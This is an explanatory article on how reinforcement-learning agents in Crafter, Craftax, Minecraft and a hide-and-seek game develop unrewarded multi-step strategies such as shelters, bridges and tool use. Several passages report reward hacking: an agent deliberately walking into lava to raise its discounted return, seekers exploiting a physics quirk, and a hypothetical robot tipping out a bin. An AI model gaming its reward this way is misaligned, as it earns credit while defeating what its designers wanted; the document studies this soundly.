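# Emergent multi-step strategies in agents trained with sparse or simple rewards

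## What does it mean to learn something that was never rewarded?

In Crafter, a small survival game modelled on Minecraft, a program learned to dig a cave at night and close the entrance with stones, where zombies couldn't reach it. The program earned no points for having a shelter, according to the full list of rewards in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021).

The program learned by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a learner tries things out, receives a number called the reward as feedback, and shifts towards whatever brought higher numbers. The designer decides only what earns the reward, and nobody shows the learner the right move. In training, the learner may develop a long sequence of useful steps that the reward did not specify, which is called an *emergent strategy*. Whether a given behaviour counts as one depends on exactly what the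 designer rewarded, and describing that precisely requires a few terms, most of them standard in the field.

### The vocabulary

The *agent* is the part of the system that chooses. Everything it cannot change at will, including how the reward is calculated, belongs to the *environment*. At each step, the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative. In Crafter, the state consists of the map, the creatures on it and the agent's inventory, but the agent sees only a picture of its surroundings and its inventory. The agent has seventeen possible actions, such as moving left, sleeping or placing a stone.

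A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. It is now usually a neural network that takes the agent's observations as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy, so "the agent learned to build a shelter" means that the policy now gives high probability to the right actions in the right situations. This does not imply that the agent has a plan or a concept of shelter. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end, such as a game of chess or, in Crafter, a life that ends with the player's death or after 10,000 steps.

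Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of all the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counted for less. Counting from step *t*, the discounted return is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step *t*, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each further step it lies in the future. If an episode ends, all the terms after the end are zero.

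The discount factor $\gamma$ matters a good deal for long strategies. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the reward 500 steps away counts for about 61%. If the game has no other rewards, even a heavily discounted one is worth pursuing. But if a small reward is nearby, it may be worth more than the discounted distant one, and the long sequence leading to the distant reward is then not worth learning.

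*Value* is the return an agent can expect from a given situation onwards, if it goes on following its policy. Where the reward measures immediate performance, the value function measures performance in the long run, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a recent textbook treatment, puts the distinction. One can also speak of the value of an action *a* in a state *s*:

$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(S_{t+1})\right]$$

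Here $v(S_{t+1})$ is the value of the state that the action leads to, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness. If the action earns no reward, the first term is zero, and the action's value comes entirely from the state it leads to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is in an open cave at dusk. If it survives the night, it can expect a return of 5 from the next day; if it dies, it gets nothing more. It survives 60% of the time if it sleeps in the open cave and 95% of the time if it sleeps behind a wall. Ignoring the discount over the night itself, sleeping at once gives an expected return of 0.6 × 5 = 3. Walling off the entrance first takes one step and gives no reward, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it raises the expected return to 0.99 × 0.95 × 5, or about 4.7. An agent that maximises return should therefore build the wall first. Building the wall is an *instrumental step*,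 meaning a step that earns no reward itself but raises the chance or size of later reward.

A step is "never rewarded" only in the narrow sense that the reward rule gives no reward for the step itself. Reward still plays a part in the learning, because the later reward makes the step worth more than its alternatives. The equation gives the true value, which the agent does not know at the outset. How a late reward comes to strengthen the early steps is a separate problem, called *credit assignment*.

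### Sparse rewards and simple rewards

Writers on this subject often use "sparse" and "simple" as if they were one property. They are two, and they affect different things.

A *sparse* reward is zero at almost every step. In the simplest version, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses, the agent gets one point for reaching one of a few goal states and zero for everything else. Every failed attempt then has the same return, whether the agent nearly reached a goal or never came close.

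Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, make the idea exact. They draw the task as a network in which each possible transition from one state to another is an edge, and define reward density as

$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{|E^+|}{|E|}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $|E^+|$ the number that pay more than the base reward, meaning the amount that most transitions pay, typically zero. The reward is sparse if the density is above zero but far below one. One of their maps has 101 edges, of which three lead to the goal and pay, so its density is about 0.03. The definition sets no threshold at which sparsity begins. It lets one rank tasks, and no more.

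The base reward matters when deciding whether a reward is sparse. Suppose every step in a maze gives a reward of −1, except the step through the exit, which gives 0. Counting non-zero rewards would classify this reward as dense. But until the agent first reaches the exit, a constant −1 is no more useful than a constant 0 for distinguishing good turns from bad ones. Relative to a base of −1, the reward is as sparse as one given only at the exit.

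A *simple* reward follows a short rule that specifies an outcome but not how to achieve it. It may arrive once an episode or at every step. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard example of a simple reward that is not sparse. In its game of hide-and-seek, an episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the hiders can prepare while the seekers cannot move, and everyone earns zero. At each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. The rule does not specify how to hide.

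A reward given only for finding one diamond is both simple and sparse. Hafner calls Crafter's own reward sparse, but it is not simple in this sense, because it is given for 22 separate achievements. Many of these, such as making a wooden pickaxe, are steps toward later ones.

The sparsity of a reward mostly affects how hard it is for the agent to start learning, while its simplicity determines how much of the method the designer has left open, and so how much room there is for a strategy to emerge. If the designer rewards every step of a strategy, the agent may carry it out very competently, but it did not come up with the strategy itself.

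### Three questions for any case

A report that an agent learned something "without being rewarded for it" is hard to assess as it stands. Three questions make it checkable.

1. Which events pay?
2. Does the step itself pay?
3. Does the step raise later pay?

Answering the first question requires reading the full reward rule, because summaries tend to leave out details. Baker and colleagues write in their introduction of "only a visibility-based reward function", but their agents also lose ten points for straying too far outside the play area. That penalty has no bearing on whether hiders build shelters, but in another case such a clause might explain the whole behaviour.

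The second question can have different answers for the same action on different occasions. In Crafter, placing a stone is one of 22 achievements, each of which earns one point the first time in an episode and nothing after that. If one of the stones in the cave mouth was the first placed in the episode, it earned a point and the rest earned nothing. Training therefore directly rewarded placing a stone, but not placing several across an entrance at night.

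The answer also changes if the designer changes the reward but not the game. To mine a diamond in Crafter, the player needs an iron pickaxe. Making one requires wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby. Building the furnace requires stone, and to get stone the player must first make a wooden pickaxe at the table. Under Hafner's reward, the player gets a reward once for each of these stages. If only the diamond were rewarded, the player would get nothing for these stages but would still have to complete them.

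Molinghen and Lenaerts call that second situation *zero-incentive dynamics*. They look for a bottleneck, the smallest set of transitions whose removal would cut every route from the start to the goal. If no transition in it gives more than the base reward, the agent has to get through a compulsory stage for no extra reward. They argue that such stages make a task hard in a way that reward density does not capture, since density measures how many transitions are rewarded and not where they are. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual definitions of sparsity for counting how often rewards arrive while ignoring how the parts of a task depend on one another. Instrumental steps need not be compulsory, though. The wall improves a player's odds of surviving the night, but with some luck a player can survive in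 the open.

The third question separates useful steps from movements that are neither rewarded nor helpful. Trained policies contain many such movements, left over from exploration or harmless enough that training never removed them. To show that an unrewarded step is instrumental, one would ideally start from the same situation with and without the step and compare the returns. A *step never rewarded but useful* is one for which the answer to the second question is no and the answer to the third is yes.

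A *step that exploits an error* usually gets the same two answers, which is a limitation of the scheme. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it drops in the bin might learn to tip the bin out and start again. Tipping out the bin earns nothing itself but increases later reward, just like the wall across the cave. The answer to the first question reveals the error in the reward, because the robot earns points for rubbish entering the bin, and it can now do that without giving the designer the clean floor they wanted.

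The error may also lie in the environment, in which case asking why the step raises later reward can reveal it. In hide-and-seek, the seekers eventually ride on top of boxes to reach the hiders' shelter, because the simulation lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't standing on the ground. The reward is as intended, and the seekers do find the hiders. Whether this is cheating depends on whether the designer wanted realistic physics or just a good game. *Reward hacking*, the usual term for the objectionable cases, means earning high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it, so identifying it requires knowing what the designer wanted as well as inspecting the rewards.

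### Two senses of "emergent"

People call a behaviour emergent when it is absent from the reward or when the designer did not foresee it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) find a similar double usage in writing about language models, where the word covers both sudden or surprising jumps in ability and abilities that nobody explicitly trained. They object to both uses. They note that emergence has no single accepted definition, but that in the study of complex systems it requires at least that a new and more compact description of the system becomes possible. They think "learning" would do for most of what people say about language models. The same applies to reinforcement learning, which is supposed to make agents pick up steps that raise their return. Calling this emergent should not make it seem mysterious.

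The closest precedent for the sense "absent from the reward" is the definition Chalmers (1990) settles on in *Thoughts on emergence*, in which someone designs a system on certain principles and interesting properties arise that were not among the designer's goals. This makes emergence relative to the goal one has in mind. Intelligence is emergent if one thinks of evolution as a process for copying genes, but not if one thinks of it as a process for producing intelligent animals. Likewise, building a furnace in Crafter is emergent if the reward is for the diamond, but not if the reward follows Hafner's list.

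Whether a behaviour is emergent in the sense of "unforeseen" depends on the observer. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) apply to robots a test for emergence in artificial systems that they had proposed with Mathieu Capcarrère in 1999. A behaviour passes the test if the designer describes the local interactions in one language, an observer who fully knows the design describes the overall behaviour in another, and the link between the two is so far from obvious that the observer is surprised. But the surprise fades as people come to understand the link, and an engineer who works with such methods every day comes to expect a certain amount of it, which Ronald and Sipper call "unsurprising surprise". In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) go further, arguing that emergence is ultimately subjective and depends less on the system than on what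 the observer perceives and already knows.

A behaviour can be emergent in either sense without the other. Sheltering in Crafter is not in the reward, but it was foreseeable, since Hafner writes in his description of the rules that the night is difficult to survive without a shelter such as a cave. Other behaviours are rewarded directly but unforeseen. A robot rewarded for forward speed also earns reward while toppling forward, which a designer who had walking in mind may well not have considered. The seekers' box-riding is emergent in both senses, because the reward has no term for boxes and Baker and colleagues had believed that an earlier stage would be the last.

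(There is also a use of the word for groups. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reserves "emergent" for behaviour that a collective shows and none of its members shows alone, and explicitly sets this apart from tool use by individual agents.)

Of the two main senses, absence from the reward is the one meant by "emergent strategy", and it is much easier to check. Anyone with the reward rule can see whether it mentions the behaviour. Showing that a behaviour was unforeseen requires knowing what the designers expected before training, and researchers seldom write that down.

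## What did agents in survival games build and grow, and what were they paid for?

The agent that closed a cave with stones also dug tunnels, bridged lakes and tended plantations of saplings. We need to know the game's rules in some detail to tell how much of this the reward covered.

### Crafter's rules and reward

Crafter is two-dimensional, and Hafner kept it simple enough that an experiment takes only hours. Every episode takes place in a new random world, a grid of 64 × 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes, and mountains that contain caves, ore and lava. The agent sees only the 9 × 7 cells around it, so it helps to remember where it last found water.

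The player has levels of health, food, water and rest. The last three fall over time, and the player restores them by eating cows or ripe fruit, drinking from a lake, and sleeping. If one of them reaches zero, the player starts losing health, and at zero health it dies. Health recovers by itself as long as the player isn't hungry, thirsty or tired. Zombies live in the grassland, and skeletons that shoot arrows live in the caves. At night more zombies appear, and the player's view becomes narrow and noisy.

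Of the seventeen actions, four move the player, one does nothing and one puts the player to sleep. The "do" action interacts with whatever is in front of the player, such as by mining a stone, drinking or hitting a zombie. Four actions place a stone, a table, a furnace or a sapling, and six make pickaxes and swords out of wood, stone or iron. Building a shelter or a bridge takes a series of moves and placed stones because no single action does it.

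The larger of the reward's two parts is a one-time point for each of the 22 achievements: collecting seven things (wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond, saplings and water), placing the four placeable objects, making the six tools, eating a cow, eating a plant, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton, and waking up after sleep.

The smaller part concerns health. The agent loses 0.1 for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every point regained. Since the player starts with the maximum of nine points, the gains can only make up for earlier losses. Leaving discounting aside, the health rewards of a whole episode therefore add up to

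$$0.1 \times (\text{final health} - 9)$$

which is never above zero and never below −0.9. A night in the open that costs four health points costs the agent 0.4, and it gets the 0.4 back if it recovers. The direct incentive to avoid zombies is thus small next to a single achievement. The indirect incentive can be much larger, because a dead player unlocks nothing more.

### What Hafner saw after 50 million steps

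The unrewarded behaviours come from an agent that Hafner trained for 50 million steps with DreamerV2, which learns to predict how the game will unfold and trains its policy on those predictions. The trained agent dug tunnel systems and built bridges across lakes. It dodged arrows, blocked them with stones, and dug through walls to reach skeletons from the side. At night it also hid in existing caves. It sometimes planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit.

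The paper's abstract also lists houses, which the fuller description leaves out; they may be the closed caves under another name. (House-building also turns up in agents that maximise empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choices can influence its future situations, and not a game's reward.)

This evidence is all qualitative. Hafner published a video but no frequencies, so readers can't tell whether the agent closed its cave on most nights or only a few. The only indication of how often plantations appeared is the word "sometimes".

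The well-known Crafter scores describe something else, namely agents that trained for one million steps, a fiftieth as long. The score is a geometric mean over the achievements:

$$1 + S = \big[(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\cdots(1+s_{22})\big]^{1/22}$$

where $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement *i*. This favours breadth. Going from 0% to 1% on the diamond doubles the product in the brackets, while going from 90% to 95% on wood raises it by about 5%. DreamerV2 scored 10.0% and human experts 50.5%. In those million steps DreamerV2 placed a stone in 29% of episodes and ate a plant in 0.1%, and it never collected iron.

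The comparison with humans is rough. The agent's percentages include its first, nearly random episodes, while the human percentages come from 100 games played by five people who had read the instructions and practised for hours. Even these people found a diamond in only 12 games and ate a plant in eight.

A much longer run shows how much the amount of training matters. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent for 100 billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a fast reimplementation of Crafter. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that learns no separate model of the game. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which their agent unlocked each of five achievements.

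| Achievement | 1 million steps | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a sapling | 85.1 | 96.4 | 97.4 | 88.4 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Collect stone | 1.6 | 76.8 | 97.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 0 | 0 | 35.3 | 74.4 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
| Collect a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 14.9 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| Eat a plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 20.3 | 52.8 |

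The agent planted saplings almost from the start, but it needed about a thousand times as much training before it ate from them with any regularity. A sapling takes hundreds of steps to ripen, and something may eat or trample it first. These numbers come from a single training run, and the agent received the game state as symbols, which is easier than reading it from a picture. They don't carry over to DreamerV2, which generally needs fewer steps, but they make it unsurprising that plantations appeared at 50 million steps and not at one million.

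### Which of the behaviours paid?

Here are the behaviours set against the reward, with the second and third questions from above as columns.

| Behaviour | Direct reward | How it can raise later reward |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a stone | 1 point, first time only | Depends on where the stone goes |
| Planting a sapling | 1 point, first time only | Makes fruit possible |
| Eating a ripe plant | 1 point, first time only | Food, and so health |
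| Waking up | 1 point, first time only | Rest, and so health |
| Digging a tunnel | None beyond the first stone collected | Access to ore, some cover from zombies |
| Bridging a lake | None beyond the first stone placed | Access to what lies on the other side |
| Closing a cave for the night | None beyond the first stone placed | Less health lost, longer life |
| Blocking an arrow with a stone | None beyond the first stone placed | Less health lost, longer life |
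| Defending saplings | None beyond the first zombie defeated | Better odds that a plant ripens |
| Second and later harvests | None | Food, and so health and longer life |

The check supports Hafner's list, since the reward covers the individual stones and saplings but not the structures. The third column is mostly deduced from the rules, though. Hafner did not, for example, compare returns with and without a tunnel, and the deduction is more convincing for some behaviours than for others.

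Tunnels are the weakest evidence of purposeful building, because an agent that mines through a mountain looking for iron leaves a tunnel behind whether or not it is of any further use. Closing a cave is better evidence. It uses stones and time and brings the agent no closer to any resource, and protection is the only obvious benefit. Sleeping players need somewhere safe, but an agent that chose its actions at random got the point for waking up in 93.6% of episodes, so earning that point hardly requires a shelter. The value of the closed cave must come mainly from the health it saves and the achievements the agent can still earn.

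Plantations are harder to interpret. Hafner interprets them as a way to secure a steady food supply, but another explanation fits the reward at least as well. The first plant eaten in an episode earns one point, as much as ten health points, and any single sapling may fail to ripen. Planting many raises the chance that at least one will ripen, and defending them raises it further. On that reading, the agent builds the plantation to earn the achievement, and the food is a by-product. Checking whether the agent keeps planting after its first harvest in an episode, when it has already earned the achievement, could distinguish the two explanations. The published description doesn't give enough detail to tell.

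### Shelters on water and the price of dying

A second group has since seen similar behaviour in far better-trained agents. For *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) trained expert agents to produce a large collection of play for training other models. They used PPO and a network with memory, and trained for ten billion steps in Craftax-Classic. When its energy ran low, an expert would build a shelter on the water and sleep there, away from the monsters that appear at night and do extra damage to sleepers. It also placed stones to block arrows, and crossed water by placing stones and then removing them, which leaves ground to walk on. Researchers have used a related game, ForageWorld, to study whether agents that behave this way look ahead to the night or merely respond to low energy.

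Hafner's agent and these experts had different rewards, however. Park and colleagues added a 10-point penalty for dying to the standard Crafter reward. Half of their recorded play comes from an expert with only that change. The other half comes from an expert that also earned 0.1 for each item it added to its inventory and lost 0.1 for each item it placed. Neither expert was rewarded for building a shelter. But the penalty for dying was as large as the reward for ten achievements, so their rewards came much closer than Hafner's to specifying "stay alive". The shelters on water are still an emergent strategy, but one that was easier to discover with these rewards.

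Park and colleagues added the death penalty because an expert trained on the standard reward alone, which covers 22 achievements and 0.1 per health point, tended to end the episode early once no achievement was left to unlock. They then trained networks to imitate the experts trained with and without the penalty. The imitator of the standard-reward expert lived for 324 steps on average and had a Crafter score of 77.7%, while the imitator of the expert trained with the penalty lived for 7,191 steps and scored 97.8%.

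Naderi and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes of their own agent after ten billion steps of training, again on the standard reward. In 69% of them, the episode ended when the agent walked into lava. Only five episodes reached the limit of 10,000 steps.

The small health reward explains why the agent walked into lava. In Craftax-Classic, walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty, while starving loses the agent 0.1 reward for each of its nine health points. Just before the agent entered the lava, its food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2% of cases, yet in 57.2% it still had full health. It therefore entered the lava shortly before the losses were due. The agent's own estimate of its future return was negative in 72% of these cases. Naderi and colleagues write of depression and suicide, but the rewards are enough to explain the behaviour.

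Running out of achievements does not explain all of the lava deaths. The agent collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes, and the published percentages imply that about three fifths of the lava deaths came in episodes without one, when at least one more point was available. The penalty for losing health accounts for these deaths too, because the agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99. A diamond it is certain to find 300 steps from now adds only about 0.05 to its discounted return, while losing one health point ten steps from now subtracts about 0.09. Unless the health comes back quickly, dying in the lava gives the agent a higher discounted return, though not a higher undiscounted total, which is what a person reading the scoreboard would care about.

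Some of the deaths may have been accidents, since lava lies in the same mountains as the ore. When Naderi and colleagues added a 2-point penalty for dying, the agent stopped ending its episodes this way and did markedly better at both diamonds and plants. A penalty would also reduce accidents, so this result alone doesn't show that the agent was dying deliberately. Together with the low food and the full health, it is fairly strong evidence that it was.

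Hafner considered a penalty for death but left it out because losing health already lowers the reward. Under Hafner's rules, falling into lava takes the player's health to zero, which should lower the reward by 0.9 if the player was at full health. The lack of a penalty for dying in lava seems to be specific to the reimplementation, and it changes the preferred ending from a slow death to a quick one. Walking into lava to increase the return is also reward hacking, since no designer of a survival game would accept it.

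The standard reward led DreamerV2 to build closed caves and a later agent to die deliberately. The two agents differ in algorithm and implementation, so they can't be compared cleanly. But DreamerV2 made iron tools only rarely, even after 50 million steps. It still had many achievements left to unlock, so it had much to gain by surviving until morning. The later agent usually had nearly all of them within a few hundred steps. A shelter is worth building only while there is reward left to collect, so an agent that seems to value its own survival may stop doing so once it has collected that reward.

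### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known result in Minecraft itself comes from a successor algorithm, DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds without human demonstrations or a curriculum of easier tasks. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, trained it from scratch ten times, and in every run it found a diamond within 100 million steps. The other algorithms they tried got as far as the iron pickaxe. According to Scientific American (2025), it takes DreamerV3 about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, and an expert human 20 to 30 minutes.

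The agent received a reward for nearly every stage of its route to a diamond. It earned a point, once per episode, for obtaining each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also gained or lost 0.01 points with each heart of health. The agent had to work out everything in between for itself, such as how to find the ore, how to stay alive, and how many of each item to collect, since a second or third log earned nothing but a later tool might require it. This involved thousands of real instrumental steps, but the order of the twelve stages came from people and did not emerge from a reward for diamonds alone.

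Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier by letting blocks break within a few steps. In the normal game, breaking a block can mean holding down a button for hundreds of steps. An untrained policy picks among 25 actions at random, and they estimated its chance of pressing the same button 400 times in a row at about 1 in 10<sup>560</sup>.

The milestone rewards probably matter a great deal. DreamerV3 used a discount factor of 0.997, at which a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 5% of its value and one 5,000 steps away for less than a millionth. If only the diamond gave a reward, collecting the first log would have almost no value to the agent, and the penalty for losing a single heart would outweigh that value many times over. The agent would also have to come across a diamond at least once before it could learn from that reward.

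*ARM-FM* (2025) tested this more directly in Craftium, an open-source game in the style of Minecraft. A PPO agent rewarded only for mining a diamond, which required gathering wood, stone and iron first, made negligible progress. The experimenters then had a language model write a "reward machine", a small program that tracks which stage the agent has reached and rewards it for moving on to the next. With these extra rewards, the same algorithm reliably learned the whole sequence. DreamerV3 is a different algorithm and might have managed without them, but Hafner and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that it would.

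More recent work on the diamond task still divides it into stages. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a later version called Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of human play, without playing the game itself. Its designers divided the recordings into 20 tasks, each with its own yes-or-no reward, and gave the agent the tasks in order at test time. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) scores agents on the sum of milestone rewards for logs, planks, pickaxes, iron and the diamond.

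### Crafter, Craftax and Minecraft in 2026

With enough training, agents can nearly reach the maximum score in the original Crafter. Park and colleagues' expert agents score 97.3%, almost twice as much as human experts, after about ten hours on a single graphics card. The million-step benchmark, by contrast, tests how quickly an agent learns. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) repeated the PPO baseline under Hafner's protocol and obtained a score of 4.8%, close to the original 4.6%.

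The full version of Craftax adds nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies, and an episode can require thousands of steps of planning. In November 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* described it as unsolved, with the best agent averaging 18% of the maximum reward.

The goal for agents in Minecraft has moved from getting a diamond to killing the Ender Dragon, which counts as finishing the game. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report that four agents running on Google's language model killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths. The agents played by writing 2,783 short programs and reading the text that came back. Their instructions about the game were a single paragraph that told them to kill the dragon and let them decide how.

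Along the way, the agents built many of the same things as the Crafter agents. They built a shelter beside a spawner of fire-throwing monsters and a bridge across a lava lake. To hunt Endermen, which teleport towards any player who looks at them, they built bunkers two blocks high and attacked from inside. Endermen are nearly three blocks tall, so they couldn't follow the agents in.

This is impressive, but it shows little about what a simple reward can produce. Nobody trained or rewarded the agents during the run; "defeat the Ender Dragon" was an instruction. Faldor and colleagues also point out that the model had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. The low bunker may well have come from that data, whereas DreamerV2 began with no knowledge of zombies or stones. Faldor and colleagues call the division of labour, the shared notes and the recovery of a dead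 teammate's belongings "emergent", meaning that they had not specifically instructed the agents to do these things.

The agents also killed themselves on purpose. The dragon had got stuck seventeen and a half hours in, and all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes so that the game would unload and reset the area. A dead player in Minecraft respawns at its bed and can return, so this was a step towards the dragon, and human players use the same shortcut.

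## How did hide-and-seek teams come to build shelters and use tools?

Crafter's zombies don't improve during training, so an agent that has learned to close its cave stays safe from them. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment, the opponents were learning too. When the hiders built shelters, the seekers learned to get into them, and the hiders then had to find a better defense. The teams went through six strategies this way, with a reward that depended on little more than who could see whom.

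### The game and what it pays

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a square floor with randomly placed walls and rooms. There are one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Each agent is a sphere that moves by applying a force to its own body. It can grab an object in front of it and drag it, or lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. Agents receive the exact position and speed of anything in their line of sight and within a 135-degree cone ahead of them, so they don't have to interpret images.

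After the 96 steps of preparation, with the seekers frozen, each of the remaining 144 steps pays the hiders +1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if not, and the seekers the opposite. If the hiders stay out of sight for *h* of those steps, their return before discounting is

$$h - (144 - h) = 2h - 144$$

and the seekers' return is the negative of that. (This leaves aside the penalty for straying outside the play area.) Each extra step out of sight is worth two points to the hiders and costs the seekers two.

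This reward is much easier to learn from than a reward for finding a diamond. With the discount factor of 0.998 used here, the reward from the first scored step is worth 83% of its full value at the start of the episode, and the reward from the last is worth 62%. A hider that drags a box into the right place during the preparation time starts to benefit within 96 steps and may keep benefiting until the episode ends.

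Baker and colleagues trained the agents with PPO and *self-play*, in which the learner's opponents run on the same policy that is being trained. One network controls every hider and seeker, and each agent acts only on what it can see itself. The opponents are therefore always about as good as the learner. This matters most early in training, because an untrained hider facing an expert seeker would get −1 at almost every step whatever it did, and would have nothing to learn from. Giving each agent its own network also led to all six strategies, but took more experience.

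### Six strategies

At first the hiders clumsily run away and the seekers clumsily chase them. As the seekers get better at chasing, a hider in the open stays out of sight for fewer steps, so solid cover becomes worth the effort. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders use the preparation time to push boxes together or against walls and lock them. If the shelter holds, *h* is 144 and the hiders get the maximum return.

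With the hiders behind walls, the seekers got −1 at every step, however well they chased. A ramp had been of little use to them while the hiders were in the open, but now it could get them over the wall. They took another 75 million episodes to learn to use it. The long delay makes sense because a seeker's reward doesn't change until it has dragged the ramp to the shelter, climbed it and jumped in.

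Suppose a seeker lands in the shelter 30 steps after its release, and the hiders stay in view for the remaining 114 steps. The hiders' return drops from 144 to 30 − 114 = −84, even though they built the same shelter. The hiders now have a reason to move the ramps, and within 10 million more episodes they learn to drag them to the edge of the play area, lock them there and build their shelter at a safe distance. They probably learned this quickly because they could already drag and lock other objects.

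The agents' behaviour then seemed to settle, and no new kind of strategy appeared for 270 million episodes. At about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to take a box to the edge of the play area, where the ramps were. Agents can't move a locked ramp, but they can still climb it. From the top, the seeker steps onto the box, grabs it and "surfs" to the shelter, using the quirk that lets agents push themselves along without touching the ground.

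The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building. This defence appeared after 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. It was only a partial solution, because the hiders now had to deal with two ramps and up to nine boxes and build a shelter in the same 96 steps. Their average reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence, which Baker and colleagues think happened because teams of one or two often ran out of time. No one could have detected the new skill from the reward alone. The researchers tracked the strategies in three separate training runs by measuring how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

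Two hiders locked 25% more boxes than one, and three locked 36% more than one. Baker and colleagues regard this as an efficient division of labour, and hiders often do each bring a box to the shelter they are building. But hiders in teams of three locked, on average, less than half as many boxes each as a hider working alone.

### How the teams set each other's tasks

Let $J(\pi, \sigma)$ be the hiders' expected return when they follow policy $\pi$ and the seekers follow policy $\sigma$. The rules of the game determine $J$ and stay the same throughout training. But the hiders learn only from games against the current seekers, and when $\sigma$ changes, a different $\pi$ may become the best one. This effectively gives the hiders a new and harder task. In 2019, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind described this process as an *autocurriculum*, a series of increasingly hard tasks that competing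 or cooperating learners set one another.

Whether a step is instrumental depends on the stage of training. Hiders never earn reward directly for dragging a ramp to the edge of the play area. Early in training, doing so wastes preparation time because seekers cannot yet use ramps. After 100 million episodes, it can prevent the hiders from losing most of their return.

Competition between the teams leads agents to new behaviour through what is usually called *exploration by exploitation*, a term that *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) also uses. Each team only does more of whatever currently earns it reward, but the other team's response puts it in situations it previously had no reason to seek out.

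Competition alone doesn't guarantee progress. Quanta Magazine notes that no amount of self-play makes an agent better than chance at rock-paper-scissors. The best reply changes whenever the opponent changes, but the replies only cycle through the same three moves. In hide-and-seek, old skills stay useful, since a hider that locks the boxes still has to deal with the ramps and build a shelter. Even so, Baker and colleagues expect no seventh strategy to emerge from the game as it stands.

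### What the result depended on

Agents needed a great deal of experience to learn from the simple reward. In a test of how training scales, a network of 1.6 million parameters took 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion frames), or 34 hours of training, to reach the ramp defence. This is somewhat more than the 110 million episodes in the account of the stages. Each update of the network used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Halving the batch made little difference to the number of episodes needed, but Baker and colleagues write that training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. OpenAI, where most of them worked, writes more cautiously in its summary that these runs did not reach the ramp defence in the number of episodes allotted, so they might have reached it with more training.

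Training also relied on information that the agents didn't have. A second network, which estimated the value of each situation but didn't choose actions, received information about the whole arena, including whatever was behind walls. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agents could see, teams trained with the same amount of computing got only as far as using ramps.

The teams also developed fewer strategies when Baker and colleagues reduced, step by step, how much the episodes varied. Normally the number of agents, the number and shape of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls all change from episode to episode. With no walls, the teams still went through four stages if everything else varied. With no walls and one agent on each side, they went through only two, and in most of these settings the hiders ran about holding boxes as movable shields.

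Baker and colleagues conclude that randomness helps new skills emerge, but the walls themselves could also explain their results. All three settings with randomly placed walls reached six stages, even with one agent on each side and always seven boxes of fixed shape. The settings that reached fewer stages all had no walls. Removing the walls makes the arena less varied, but it also removes the rooms and corners that make a shelter easy to build, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

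Smaller design changes, such as changing the minimum number of long boxes or giving each agent its own lock instead of one shared by the team, could also drastically increase the experience agents needed to learn. So although the reward did not specify a method, the designers had made tool use feasible by providing movable boxes and ramps, a way to lock them, and time to prepare.

The available objects shape the strategy. In a simpler arena with a single room and one or two doors, the ramp can't be locked. The hiders still learned to defend against it by pulling it into the room with them before blocking the doors.

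### Strategies that nobody wanted

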